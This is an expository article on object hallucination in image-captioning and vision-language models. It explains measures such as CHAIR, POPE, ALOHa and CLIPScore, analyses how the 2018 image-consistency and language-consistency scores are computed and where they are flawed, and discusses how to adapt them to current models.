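# Image consistency and object hallucination: does stronger visual processing make captioners invent fewer objects?

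## Captioners, invented objects and the claim about vision

Captioners are models that write descriptions of pictures. They range from the small networks of the 2010s, which wrote one short sentence, to vision-language models such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen-VL, which write paragraphs about a picture and answer questions on it. All of them sometimes invent objects, meaning that they name things the picture does not contain, such as a sink in a kitchen without one. Researchers call this error object hallucination. It matters most to readers who cannot check the picture, such as blind people who use automatic captions on social media. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure of the error that is still widely used, and drew a conclusion about vision's role in it.

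### How a captioner works

A captioner has a vision encoder that turns the image into numerical features, a language decoder that writes the text, and a link that converts the features into a form the decoder accepts. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for Gemma 3. The encoder has about 417 million parameters. It divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a list of numbers for each square. Averaging over neighbouring squares reduces these to 256 lists, called "visual tokens". A linear projection (multiplication by a learned matrix) then gives each visual token the same length as the lists that represent words in the decoder, and all 256 go into the decoder's prompt with the user's request.

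The decoder writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At step t it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

where x is the image with the request and y_1 to y_{t−1} are the tokens already written. It adds one token to the text, usually a probable one, and repeats the computation. An invented object therefore becomes part of the input for everything after it. Rohrbach and colleagues tested this by blocking a captioner from writing the names of absent objects and comparing its captions with the unblocked ones. After the point of invention, the following words differed 47.3% of the time, and one invention could bring on another (a "cat" that was not there led to a "chair" that was not there either).

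In 2018 the decoder was a recurrent network, the LSTM, which carries a running state from word to word and which researchers trained only on captions. Some captioners used the image features once, to set the initial state. Others supplied them again at every word, and those with "attention" learned to weight different regions of the image as the sentence progressed. The sentences averaged nine words. The decoder of a current model is a large language model, already trained extensively on text before it receives any images. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method: developers train the encoder and the language model separately, align the two on pairs of images and texts, and then fine-tune all or parts of the combined model on instructions about images. The language model is now much larger than the vision encoder,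 which makes up roughly a tenth of the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

Not every new model has a separate encoder and decoder. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists vision encoders of 150 million and 550 million parameters for most of the family, but the "unified" 12-billion-parameter model has no separate vision encoder. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports that this model's early-to-middle layers behave like an encoder, and that its output depends strongly on the internal states at the image positions up to layer 22. In such a model, "encoder" and "decoder" name stages of one network, and only experiments can show where the encoder stage ends.

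### Invented, missed and misdescribed

Suppose a photograph shows a white dog asleep beside a sofa. A caption that mentions a dog and a cat has an invented object, the cat. A caption that mentions only the sofa has a missed object, the dog. "A brown dog" gets an attribute wrong and "a dog on a sofa" gets a relation wrong, though both name only things that are present. A caption that misnames the dog as a sheep both invents a sheep and misses the dog.

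Rohrbach and colleagues considered missing an object less serious than inventing one, because a caption is a summary and isn't expected to list everything. They cited a film-description contest in which human judges cared more about correctness than detail, and a study in which visually impaired users differed over whether they preferred coverage or correctness. A captioner can invent fewer objects by saying less, so a drop in invented objects can't be taken as a sign of better vision without checking whether the captioner also missed more objects.

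### CHAIR

The 2018 measure is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It comes in two versions, one per object mention and one per caption:

CHAIRi = invented object mentions ÷ all object mentions

CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

Lower scores are better in both. CHAIR identifies invented objects by comparing each generated caption with a list of what the picture contains. The list comes from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined and labelled objects of 80 classes, and other people wrote reference captions. The CHAIR program splits a generated caption into words, changes plurals to singular and uses a list of synonyms to map words to classes, so that "player" counts as a person. A rule for compounds prevents "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The program processes the reference captions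 in the same way, and counts an object as present if either the outlines or the reference captions include it.

Both COCO's object outlines and human captions are necessary. The only tables COCO outlines are dining tables, while people writing captions also use "table" for coffee tables and side tables. But people leave many objects out of their captions. With either source alone, Rohrbach and colleagues got hallucination rates that were too high.

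The paper's example is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," written by a 2018 system called Neural Baby Talk. The caption mentions three objects (woman, cell phone, bench), but the picture has no bench. CHAIRi is therefore 1/3, or 0.33, and CHAIRs is 1 because the only caption contains an invented object. A second captioner wrote that a woman is talking on a cell phone, and scored 0 on both. Together, the two captions contain five object mentions, one of them invented, so CHAIRi is 0.20 and CHAIRs is 0.50. Yet the older measure CIDEr, which compares a caption with the reference captions, gave the caption with the bench a higher score, 0.87 to 0.54.

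CHAIR is still used, but on much longer texts. In a fairly typical set-up, *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) asks for a detailed description of each of 500 COCO images, with up to 512 tokens per answer. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, ran six open models on 5,000 COCO images and found that between 15% and 26% of the different objects named in the captions were invented. That is higher than the 5 to 13% of 2018, but the two ranges are hard to compare because length alone changes the score. Li and colleagues gave LLaVA two requests that mean nearly the same thing, one for "a short caption" and one for "a brief description". From the first request to the second, the average text grew from 64 to 91 words, CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and CHAIRs rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. LLaVA also went from slightly better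 than a rival model on CHAIRi to slightly worse.

The string matching also makes mistakes. Chen and colleagues had to drop the word "orange" from their counts because the program counted the colour as the fruit, and they note that describing an empty park as a fine place for people to spend an afternoon counts as a mention of people. The limited vocabulary is a more serious problem, because an invented nun or loaf of bread falls outside the 80 classes and is not counted. CHAIR also does not penalise omissions, so a caption can avoid invented objects by naming no objects. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, therefore recommends reporting caption length and supported content alongside CHAIR. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* adds object recall, the share of the objects present that the captions name, and *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation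 and Detection* (2025) describes the CC-Eval benchmark, which adds a similar measure of coverage.

### Measures without a fixed vocabulary

*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the word list with a language model. The model extracts the visible objects from the caption and the reference captions, except those the caption marks as uncertain ("possibly a frisbee"). An object detector adds the objects it finds in the image to the reference list. A second model scores how similar in meaning each caption object is to each reference object, so that "wolf" for a dog is a smaller error than "potato". A matching algorithm then pairs the two lists one to one to maximize total similarity. Each caption object's score is its similarity to its match, and the caption's score is the lowest of these.

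On captions whose errors experts had marked, ALOHa correctly identified a wrong element in 20.3% of the faulty captions and CHAIR in 6.7%. Both figures are low partly because the set includes wrong verbs and relations. On images with objects beyond COCO's classes, ALOHa scored 45.2% and CHAIR 14.4%. CHAIR did better when the test swapped one COCO object for another, scoring 79% to ALOHa's 40%, since its word list covers those objects.

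ALOHa still needs good reference captions. Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues (2025) point out in *OVFact* that one-to-one pairing goes wrong when the reference list is incomplete. In one of their examples, "sunglasses" was paired with "cell phone". Their measure needs no human annotation. A language model lists the objects in the caption, and a detector and a segmentation model, which can both search for any phrase, look for each object in the image. Precision is the share of listed objects that either tool finds. For recall, each thing known or estimated to be in the image is scored by its similarity to the closest match in the caption, and these scores are averaged. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a captioner can't do well by naming almost nothing. However, the measure depends on machine vision. In checks on two data sets, the step that looks for objects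 in the image reached a specificity of 0.72 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect. A detector that fails in the same ways as the captioner's encoder would also accept the captioner's mistakes.

OpenCHAIR, another extension of CHAIR, has a language model judge each object as real, hallucinated or uncertain. *AdaIAT* (2026) defines the score as the number of hallucinated objects divided by the total number of hallucinated and real objects, excluding uncertain ones. None of these extensions has replaced CHAIR. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), no single measure has become standard, and researchers commonly report CHAIR alongside POPE, a different kind of test.

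### POPE

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) so that results would not depend on the length or wording of captions. It consists of questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" The standard version has 500 COCO images with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the data set ("popular"), or from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture ("adversarial"). The adversarial setting is usually the hardest.

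There are two ways to be wrong. A "yes" about an absent object corresponds to an invented object, and a "no" about a present one to a missed object. Accuracy adds them up:

accuracy = 1 − (absent objects affirmed + present objects denied) ÷ all questions

Two models can thus have the same accuracy but make very different errors. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) reports the separate counts for 17 models, including two sizes of InternVL2.5 that illustrate this. Each count is out of 3,000 questions and averaged over the three procedures. F1, POPE's main score, combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that get a "yes".

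| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Absent objects affirmed | Present objects denied | F1 with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 89.5% | 90.1% | 217 | 98 | 91.3% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 89.4% | 88.7% | 64 | 254 | 94.1% |

The smaller model affirmed more than three times as many absent objects, but it had the best F1 of all 17 models on the original labels. Anyone using POPE to study invented objects therefore needs to look at the number of absent objects affirmed separately from F1.

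The last column reflects a second problem, which is that some of the official answers are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein relabelled the images and found errors in 9.3% of the "yes" answers, where the object was absent, and 1.7% of the "no" answers, where it was present. Many of the larger model's supposed misses were correct answers. Current systems are accurate enough that labelling errors can outnumber their real mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) reports 234 apparent mistakes among the answers its system gave after a single look at the image. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were still mistakes.

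Researchers disagree about whether answers to such questions indicate what a model will write in free captions. Li and colleagues found close agreement in the two models they checked. MiniGPT-4's captions, for example, mentioned only five of the 1,445 objects for which it had answered "no". Wysoczańska and colleagues object that skill at answering questions does not necessarily carry over to captioning. In POPE the question supplies the object's name, whereas in a caption the decoder has to produce it, after other words that have already made some names likely.

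### Two suspected causes

Rohrbach and colleagues identified two likely causes of invented objects. The captioner may misread the image, for example by calling another animal a cat. It may also follow the language prior, which is the decoder's prediction of the next word from the text alone. For almost every captioner they studied, the most common invented object was a dining table, which often came after "sitting" or "top". Invented sinks often came after "kitchen", and invented beds after "laying".

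Such patterns do not show whether the decoder or the encoder is responsible, although they look like an effect of language. Li and colleagues found that, in four models, between 42% and 55% of the invented objects were among the ten most frequent in COCO, and that objects which often appear together tend to be invented together. A decoder could learn these patterns from text, but an encoder could also learn them from thousands of pictures in which kitchens have sinks.

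The position of invented objects in a caption is ambiguous in the same way. They come late, on average at the sixth word of nine in the 2018 captions, and Chen and colleagues found that in current models an object's position in the text predicts whether it is invented nearly as well as the best signals from inside the model. One explanation is that the decoder relies increasingly on its own earlier words. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that models describe large, obvious things first and leave small ones, which are harder to recognise, for the end. When they told LLaVA-1.5-13B to start with the smallest and least obvious things, invented objects appeared much earlier in the caption. This suggests that difficulty in recognising objects is at least part of the explanation.

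The two causes can also work together. If the features carry little information about whether there is a table, the caption will depend on the prior, and an error that looks linguistic will have started with weak vision. A better encoder should help in that case, but it should help much less if the features already show that there is no table and the decoder writes "table" anyway.

Rohrbach and colleagues used the term "image consistency" for how closely a captioner's errors agree with a model that receives only the image. They found that captioners with higher image consistency often invented fewer objects, and inferred that "strong visual processing is important for avoiding hallucination".

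## How image consistency and language consistency are computed

Image consistency and language consistency compare a captioner's errors with the predictions of two simpler models, a classifier that uses only the image and a text model that uses only the preceding words. Rohrbach and colleagues defined the scores in a few sentences of the 2018 paper and released the scripts that compute them. The definitions are somewhat ambiguous. The scripts resolve most of the ambiguity and are the better guide because they produced the paper's numbers.

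### Image consistency

The image-only model is a multi-label classifier. For each picture it gives a separate probability for each of COCO's 80 object classes, and these need not add up to 1, because a picture can contain a dog, a couch and a clock at once. Rohrbach and colleagues trained it on the same visual features that the captioners received, which came from an image-recognition network called ResNet-101. For the training labels they used CHAIR's own rule for what a picture contains. The score then takes four steps:

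1. Run CHAIR on the captions and keep every mention of an invented object, together with its image.
2. Take the COCO class that CHAIR assigned to each word (dining table for "desk").
3. Look up the classifier's output for that class on that image, P(w|I).
4. Add up these values and divide by the number of invented mentions.

If a captioner has n invented mentions, and w_k is the class of the k-th one and I_k its image, then

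image consistency = [P(w_1|I_1) + P(w_2|I_2) + … + P(w_n|I_n)] ÷ n.

A high value means that the classifier, too, considered the invented objects likely.

The sum includes only invented objects, so two captioners with the same errors get the same score even if one names twice as many real objects. If a captioner never invents an object, its score is undefined because the script would divide by zero.

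This is clear from the code but not from the paper, which describes a caption's score as "the average of P(w|I) for all MSCOCO objects" (MSCOCO is COCO's full name). That could also mean all the COCO objects in the caption, whether right or wrong. *Visual Understanding through Natural Language* (Hendricks, 2019), a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's authors, repeats the sentence unchanged.

The two readings give very different measures. Suppose the classifier gives an average score of 0.8 to objects that are present and 0.2 to invented ones. If the average covered all mentioned objects, a captioner with 5% invented mentions would score 0.77 and one with 18% would score 0.69. Captioners that invent less would score higher simply because more of the objects they mention are present, so image consistency would correlate with CHAIR almost automatically. Under the released code, both captioners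 score 0.2, so any correlation must come from the kind of errors they make.

The paper and the code also differ in how they combine captions. The paper defines the score for one caption, which suggests averaging within each caption first, but the script pools the invented mentions from all captions and averages them together. If one caption has a single invented object scored 0.9 and another has three scored 0.1 each, the pooled mean is 0.3, while averaging within each caption first gives 0.5. Pooling gives more weight to captions with several errors, and it counts an object twice if the caption names it twice.

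The script uses one file of classifier outputs for all captioners tested on the same split of COCO, so two captioners that invent a fork in the same picture get the same value for it. Their scores can differ only because of which objects they invent and in which pictures. The paper also used a "robust" split of COCO, in which the pairs of objects in the test captions do not occur together in the training captions. This split has its own file of classifier outputs, so when a captioner's score changes between the two splits, the change may come partly from the classifier.

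### Language consistency

The text-only model is an LSTM that Rohrbach and colleagues trained on COCO's captions to predict the next word from the previous ones. To score an invented word, the script sorts the whole vocabulary from most to least probable according to the model's predictions at that point in the caption. The invented word's position in this list is its rank, R. A rank of 1 means that the word was the text model's top prediction.

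For a single word, language consistency is 1/R. For a captioner with n invented mentions, the script divides the number of mentions by the sum of their ranks:

language consistency = n ÷ (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n).

This is the inverse of the mean rank. It is easy to confuse with the mean of the inverse ranks, which is a standard measure in the evaluation of search engines:

mean inverse rank = (1/R_1 + 1/R_2 + … + 1/R_n) ÷ n.

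With two invented words at ranks 1 and 99, the script gives 2 ÷ 100 = 0.02, while the mean of the inverse ranks is (1 + 0.01) ÷ 2, or about 0.5. The script's score can never be higher than the mean inverse rank, and it is very sensitive to a few large ranks. If 99 invented words have rank 2 and one has rank 5,000, the mean rank is about 52 and the score is 0.02, although the text model nearly predicted 99 of the 100 words. The mean inverse rank would be 0.495. A low language consistency can therefore mean that the text model gave poor ranks to most of the invented words, or very poor ranks to a few.

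Image consistency uses the COCO class, while language consistency uses the exact word in the caption. Even when the text model strongly predicts a person, it splits the probability among "man", "woman", "boy", "people" and many other words, so an invented "lady" can rank poorly. For a compound such as "cell phone", the script ranks only "cell".

The text model never receives the image, but it receives the captioner's earlier words, most of which describe the image correctly. After "a kitchen with a stove and a", a sink is a good guess because the captioner has already recognised a kitchen and a stove. High language consistency thus shows that the preceding words make the invented object likely, but some of the information in those words may have come from the image.

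### The fork example

Rohrbach and colleagues illustrated both scores with the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork," written for a picture that has no fork. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, and the language model predicted fork, spoon and bowl for the last word. The paper gives no probabilities, so those in the table are invented for illustration.

| Object | Illustrative classifier output | In the caption? | Counts towards image consistency? |
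|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 0.95 | Yes, correctly | No |
| Bowl | 0.80 | No | No |
| Carrot | 0.65 | No | No |
| Dining table | 0.55 | No | No |
| Fork | 0.08 | Yes, invented | Yes |

"Plate" and "food" are not COCO objects, so CHAIR finds two mentions, broccoli and fork, and marks the fork as invented. The image consistency of this error is 0.08. The language model ranks "fork" first, so R = 1 and language consistency is 1, the highest possible value. The error is therefore consistent with the language model but not with the image model. Averaging over both objects would have given (0.95 + 0.08) ÷ 2 = 0.515, and the broccoli would have made the caption look fairly consistent with the image model.

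Suppose the same captioner invents a bench in another picture, where the classifier gives "bench" a probability of 0.40 and the language model ranks it fourth. If those are its only two errors, its image consistency is (0.08 + 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.24, and its language consistency is 2 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.40. These scores are on different scales, one a probability and the other an inverse rank, so the higher language consistency doesn't show that language explains more of the errors. Each score is useful only for comparing captioners. Both scores can also be high for the same error, as they would be if the language model had ranked "bench" first and the classifier had given it 0.9. The scores then wouldn't show which of the two influences produced the word.

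### What changes the image score

CHAIR's rule both labels the classifier's training data and decides which objects are invented, so the correct output for every object in the sum is 0. A perfect classifier would therefore give every captioner an image consistency of 0. The score can distinguish between captioners only where the classifier is wrong or unsure, so it depends heavily on which classifier is used.

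Sharing features between the classifier and the captioner affects how errors are scored. Suppose a picture contains a spoon but no fork, and the ResNet-101 features barely distinguish the two. A classifier that uses those features will give "fork" a substantial probability, so a captioner that writes "fork" will get a high score for the error. A classifier with sharper features would give "fork" a probability near 0, and the same error would seem unrelated to the image. Sharing features works well when all the captioners have the same encoder, as in the 2018 comparison. When their encoders differ, each captioner needs its own classifier, and a better encoder can then lower the score because its classifier gives absent objects lower probabilities.

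Calibration, the match between a classifier's probabilities and how often it is right, also affects the score. Suppose captioner A invents two objects, each with a classifier output of 0.30, and captioner B invents two with outputs of 0.50 and 0.05. A scores higher, 0.30 to 0.275. If a more confident classifier keeps the objects in the same order but squares the odds of each, A's score falls to 0.16 and B's to 0.25, so B now scores higher even though the captions haven't changed. The released script averages the stored "raw_output" values without calibrating them. The repository contains these outputs but no code for training the classifier, so a new study has to make its own choices about training and calibration.

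Common objects raise the image consistency score even when the image gives no evidence for them. When a classifier can't recognize anything in a picture, its outputs tend toward each class's frequency in the training data. If tables were in 15% of the training pictures and toasters in 0.2%, an invented table would score about 0.15 and an invented toaster about 0.002. Rohrbach and colleagues found that furniture made up between 20% and 50% of invented objects, depending on the captioner, so some of the difference between two captioners' scores could come from how often they invent furniture. Subtracting each class's average output on pictures without that object would remove most of this effect, but the script doesn't do this. Language consistency has a similar weakness, because a text model ranks common words highly in many contexts.

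Labelling mistakes also distort the average, especially for good captioners. If a picture contains a chair that the annotators missed, CHAIR counts a correct "chair" as invented, and the classifier may rightly give it a high probability. Suppose this happens once in every 100 mentions, and the classifier gives the missed object 0.8 and real inventions 0.2 on average. A captioner with 15 real inventions per 100 mentions would score 0.24. One with four would score 0.32, because labelling mistakes make up a larger share of its apparent errors. In this example, image consistency rises as hallucination falls, even though the two captioners' real errors are equally consistent with the image model.

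Finally, there may be few errors to average. Depending on the captioner, 7.4% to 17.7% of the captions in the main 2018 comparison contained an invented object. Those captions came from beam search, which kept five candidate sentences and usually reduced hallucination. The script for the consistency scores instead reads captions written with a beam size of 1, where the captioner takes the most probable word at each step. The scores therefore describe a different set of errors from those in the main comparison.

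If the classifier's outputs for invented objects have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.06 for an average over 100 independent errors and about ±0.02 for an average over 1,000. The margin widens as a captioner improves, because a better captioner makes fewer errors to measure. The released script reports the averages without confidence intervals.

### Scoring current captioners

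Current captioners are not limited to COCO's 80 classes, so an updated score must first have a way to find invented objects outside that list. *CLOSE* (2026) introduces a method of the same name that checks objects as a captioner writes them, and tests it with Qwen3-VL-8B on 500 images. Claude Opus 5.5 judged every noun in the captions. Without CLOSE, the captions contained 312 invented objects, 153 of them outside the test's official vocabulary. When CLOSE checked only the official vocabulary, the invented objects within it disappeared, but those outside it rose to 210 because the captioner rewrote some objects in other words. Image consistency with a fixed vocabulary would have been undefined for those captions, because no errors within that vocabulary remained to score. ALOHa, from Petryk and colleagues, could supply a more complete list of invented objects.

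The list also has to leave out objects that a caption mentions without claiming they are there, like the people who might enjoy an empty park. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, also include depictions ("a painting of a ship") and denials ("no cars are visible"). They estimate that such mentions make up 28–37% of what CHAIR counts as invented in four newer models, against about 2% in the older LLaVA-1.5. Leaving them in the list would distort image consistency in both directions. A classifier might well detect a ship in a painting of one, which would raise the score, but it should give a low probability to cars that a caption correctly says are absent, which would lower it. In their data set, the largest group was mentions of an object's purpose, as in the park example, for LLaVA-1.5 and pictures of objects for InternVL3-8B.

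The next requirement is an image-only model that can give a value to any word. One candidate comes from inside the captioner. The logit lens is a technique that applies the decoder's final step, which turns an internal state into word probabilities, to states from earlier layers. *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2024) applied it to the states at the image positions and defined a model's "internal confidence" in an object as the highest probability found there:

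c(w, I) = the maximum of P_{l,i}(w) over all layers l and image positions i.

Here P_{l,i}(w) is the probability that the lens gives to word w at layer l and position i. Internal confidence differed between present and absent objects, and high values tended to occur where the object was in the image. Replacing P(w|I) with c(w, I) and averaging over the invented objects would give an image consistency score without a fixed vocabulary.

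This works as an image-only measure because readings from the visual tokens usually don't depend on the user's request. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that in most of these models the image comes before the request, and each position can draw only on earlier positions. InstructBLIP is an exception, as Chen and colleagues note, because it uses the request when it computes its image features. Its internal confidence could therefore change with the wording of the request. The visual tokens' states contain no information from the caption, but unlike the ResNet-101 features of 2018, they have passed through layers of the language decoder.

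Internal confidence is not a calibrated probability that an object is present. The probability at each position is divided among all the words in the vocabulary, so "couch" and "sofa" may split it between them, whereas the 2018 classifier judged each class separately. Internal confidence is also a maximum over layers and visual tokens, which tends to grow with their number, and models differ in how many they have. The layer matters too. In LLaVA examples from *Encoded but Unused*, the lens recovered "hat" and "bowl" from the earliest layers but "plate" only from the middle ones. That paper uses each word's rank instead of its probability, which would reduce the dependence on confidence but not on the layer.

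A better lens would change the score again. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) transforms the image states before reading them and separates present from absent COCO objects almost perfectly across layers, whereas the ordinary logit lens works only in late layers. But as with the 2018 classifier, the more reliably a lens rejects absent objects, the closer every captioner's image consistency should come to 0. A study would therefore have to choose the lens in advance and use the same kind for every captioner. The 2026 paper also tested only single-token object names. For longer names, Chen and colleagues follow earlier work and score only the first token, much as the 2018 script ranked only the "cell" in "cell phone".

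An updated language score needs a text-only model, and the captioner's own decoder can serve as one if the image is blank. Chen and colleagues gave models their own earlier captions with a plain grey image, and classed an error as language-based if the next predicted token was still the invented object. This is a coarse version of language consistency because it only distinguishes rank 1 from all other ranks. An object that drops from first place to second counts as sensitive to the image, even though the decoder still ranks it highly based on the preceding words. Keeping the full rank would preserve that information. The new score would also differ slightly in meaning from the 2018 score, because it would use the predictions of the captioner's own decoder instead of those of a separate model trained on COCO captions.

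Repeated mentions are a bigger problem in long captions. Once a description mentions a dog that isn't in the image, the text alone makes "dog" likely in later sentences. The 2018 script would count each of those later mentions as another error with a good rank. Chen and colleagues avoid this by scoring only the first mention of each object.

Sample size is still a problem because current tests often use only 500 images. On the 500 images in the CLOSE test, Qwen3-VL-8B invented objects from the official vocabulary only about 160 times. Errors in the same caption are also not independent, since one invented object can lead to another. Hsu and colleagues measured hallucination rates on 2,000 images per model and estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole images, which keeps each caption's errors together. The same procedure would suit both consistency scores.

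## Agreement with the image, dependence on it and correctness

"Consistent with the image" can mean at least three things besides the 2018 score. Caption-image agreement means that the caption matches the picture according to a separate scorer. Image dependence means that the caption's words change when the picture changes. Correctness means that the objects the caption names are in the picture. A captioner with excellent vision should do well on all three, but real models often do well on one and poorly on another, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

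### Caption-image agreement

The best-known measure of agreement relies on CLIP, a model that judges how well a text fits an image. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used a version of CLIP in which one network turns the image into a list of 512 numbers (a vector) and another network does the same for the text. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images from the web. Training pushed the vectors of matching images and texts towards the same direction and those of mismatched ones apart. If c is the caption's vector and v the image's, then

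CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0).

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Hessel and colleagues generally observed cosines between 0 and 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 stretches the scores to a range of roughly 0 to 1. The measure needs no reference captions or list of objects.

Because the whole caption becomes one vector, a single invented object in a long caption has little effect. A simplified model shows why. Suppose that every object has its own direction, that all these directions are at right angles, and that each vector is the sum of the directions of its objects. For an image with m objects and a caption that names n of them plus k absent ones,

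cos(c, v) = n ÷ √(m × (n + k)).

Adding one invented spoon to a true caption that names n objects multiplies the cosine by √(n ÷ (n + 1)). The score falls by 29% if the caption named one object, but by only 2.4% if it named 20. The cosine also rises as the caption covers more of the image. For an image with 25 objects, a caption with 20 real objects and the spoon has a cosine of 0.87, while a caption with two real objects and no invented ones has 0.28. These numbers are only illustrative, because CLIP's text network does not simply add up objects. The real drop from adding the spoon could be even smaller, since "spoon" fits most kitchens and its direction is probably close to those of "fork" and "plate".

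CLIPScore usually gives a short caption a lower score when it names a wrong object. Hessel and colleagues took human captions for 32,000 COCO images and paired each with a copy in which one noun phrase was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The true caption got the higher score in 87.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. But a user with only one caption has nothing to compare it with, and a score of 0.7 could belong to a plain true caption or a rich one with an error. CLIPScore can also make the same mistakes as the captioner, because many captioners, including LLaVA, use CLIP's image network as their vision encoder.

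In *GAVEL*, Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026) test whether models can identify specific errors instead of giving an overall score. Given an image and a sentence of about 25 words, a model has to explain what is wrong with the sentence and draw a box around the relevant part of the image. GPT-5's explanations averaged 70 points out of 100, and 78 for errors about objects, although GPT-5 was also the grader. Its boxes were much worse, with only 34.1% passing even the loosest test of overlap with the annotators' boxes, which required the shared area to be at least 30% of the total area the two boxes covered. A model can therefore often explain a mismatch without locating the evidence for it.

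### Image dependence

Image dependence compares a captioner's predictions with and without the picture. Let I be the image, T the request and the words written so far, and w a possible next word. The effect of the image on that word is the log ratio

r(w) = log₂ [p(w | I, T) ÷ p(w | T)].

A positive value means that the image made the word more likely, and a negative value means that it made the word less likely. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so one bit is a doubling of the probability. The effect on the whole prediction is the average of these ratios, weighted by the probabilities with the image:

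D = Σ p(w | I, T) × r(w), summed over all words w.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. It is 0 if the image changes nothing and positive otherwise.

Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with a fridge but no sink, and the captioner has written "A kitchen with a stove and a". To keep the sum short, suppose also that only three words can come next.

| Next word | With the image | Without it | Log ratio | Contribution to D |
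|---|---|---|---|---|
| fridge | 0.70 | 0.35 | +1.00 | +0.70 |
| sink | 0.20 | 0.64 | −1.68 | −0.34 |
| cat | 0.10 | 0.01 | +3.32 | +0.33 |

D is about 0.70 bits, so the image has a substantial effect. Yet a captioner that chooses words in proportion to their probabilities will still write "sink" one time in five. The negative log ratio for "sink" would show that this error came from the language prior, against the evidence of the image. D would not show this, because it describes the prediction as a whole and is the same whichever word the captioner writes.

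"Cat" has the highest log ratio of the three. The ratio is the same whether there is a cat in the kitchen or the encoder has mistaken a rolled-up towel for one. Huang makes this point about documents. If a passage contains a wrong date, removing the passage may lower the probability of that date more than that of any other word, so relying more on the passage can make the answer less accurate.

A low log ratio is also hard to interpret. No probability can exceed 1, so r(w) is at most log₂ (1 ÷ p(w | T)). If the text alone gives "sofa" a probability of 0.9, the image can add at most 0.15 bits, even if the captioner recognises the sofa perfectly. The output would then be almost the same as if the captioner had ignored the image, even though the image confirmed the prior's prediction.

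The result also depends on how researchers remove the image. If they leave it out, the model may reply that it has not received one. If they replace it with a grey rectangle, the model can describe the rectangle, and if they substitute another photograph, that photograph provides different evidence. Many studies compare only the final texts, not the probabilities. *Mirage Probes* (2026), for instance, compares a model's response to an image and a question with its response to the question alone. It treats this comparison as a proxy because the output alone does not show whether the model used the image.

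### Four test cases

Correctness requires only that the named object is in the picture, however the captioner arrived at the name. CHAIR and POPE both measure it, within the limits of their labels and vocabulary. Four cases show how it differs from the other properties:

- A lucky guess. The captioner writes "sink" because the sentence is about a kitchen. There is a sink, but it would have written the same without the picture.
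- A steady misreading. The captioner calls a certain dog a cat every time, and stops mentioning a cat when the picture is gone.
- A long caption that names 20 objects correctly and invents a spoon.
- A caption so vague that it can hardly be wrong: "an animal", for a photograph of a dog.

| Case | Correctness (CHAIR) | Agreement (CLIPScore) | Image dependence | Image consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
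| Lucky guess | No error | High | About 0 | Undefined |
| Dog misread as a cat | Error | Usually lower than for "dog" | High | High if the classifier also confuses them, otherwise low |
| One invented spoon | CHAIRi 0.05, CHAIRs 1 | Barely lower than without the spoon | High on average, but the spoon's own value may be low | The classifier's output for "spoon" |
| "An animal" | No error | Limited by the lack of detail | Low | Undefined |

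The vague caption does well only on correctness. "Animal" is not one of COCO's 80 classes, so there is nothing for CHAIR to count. If a captioner wrote "an animal" under every picture, its image dependence would be 0. Using the phrase only for pictures of animals would still limit how high the score could go. If the text alone gives "animal" a probability of 0.25, the image can add at most 2 bits, while a "dog" with a probability of 0.05 can gain 4.3. The vague caption would also do badly on a stricter measure of agreement. *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) uses CLIP to search a set of test images for the one closest to the caption, and counts how often the search returns the right picture. "An animal" would fit hundreds of COCO's photographs, so the search would have little basis for picking the right one.

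Image consistency is undefined in two of the four cases, because neither contains an invented object. A captioner could therefore make any number of lucky guesses without affecting the score. When a captioner calls a dog a cat, the score is highest if the classifier makes the same mistake, so a high score here is little evidence of strong vision.

High image consistency does not establish image dependence either, since the classifier and the preceding words can favour the same absent object. Image dependence can also occur with low consistency. If the link between encoder and decoder distorts good features, the captioner may invent an object based entirely on the image, even though a classifier using the same features rejects that object.

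### Correct answers that do not depend on the image

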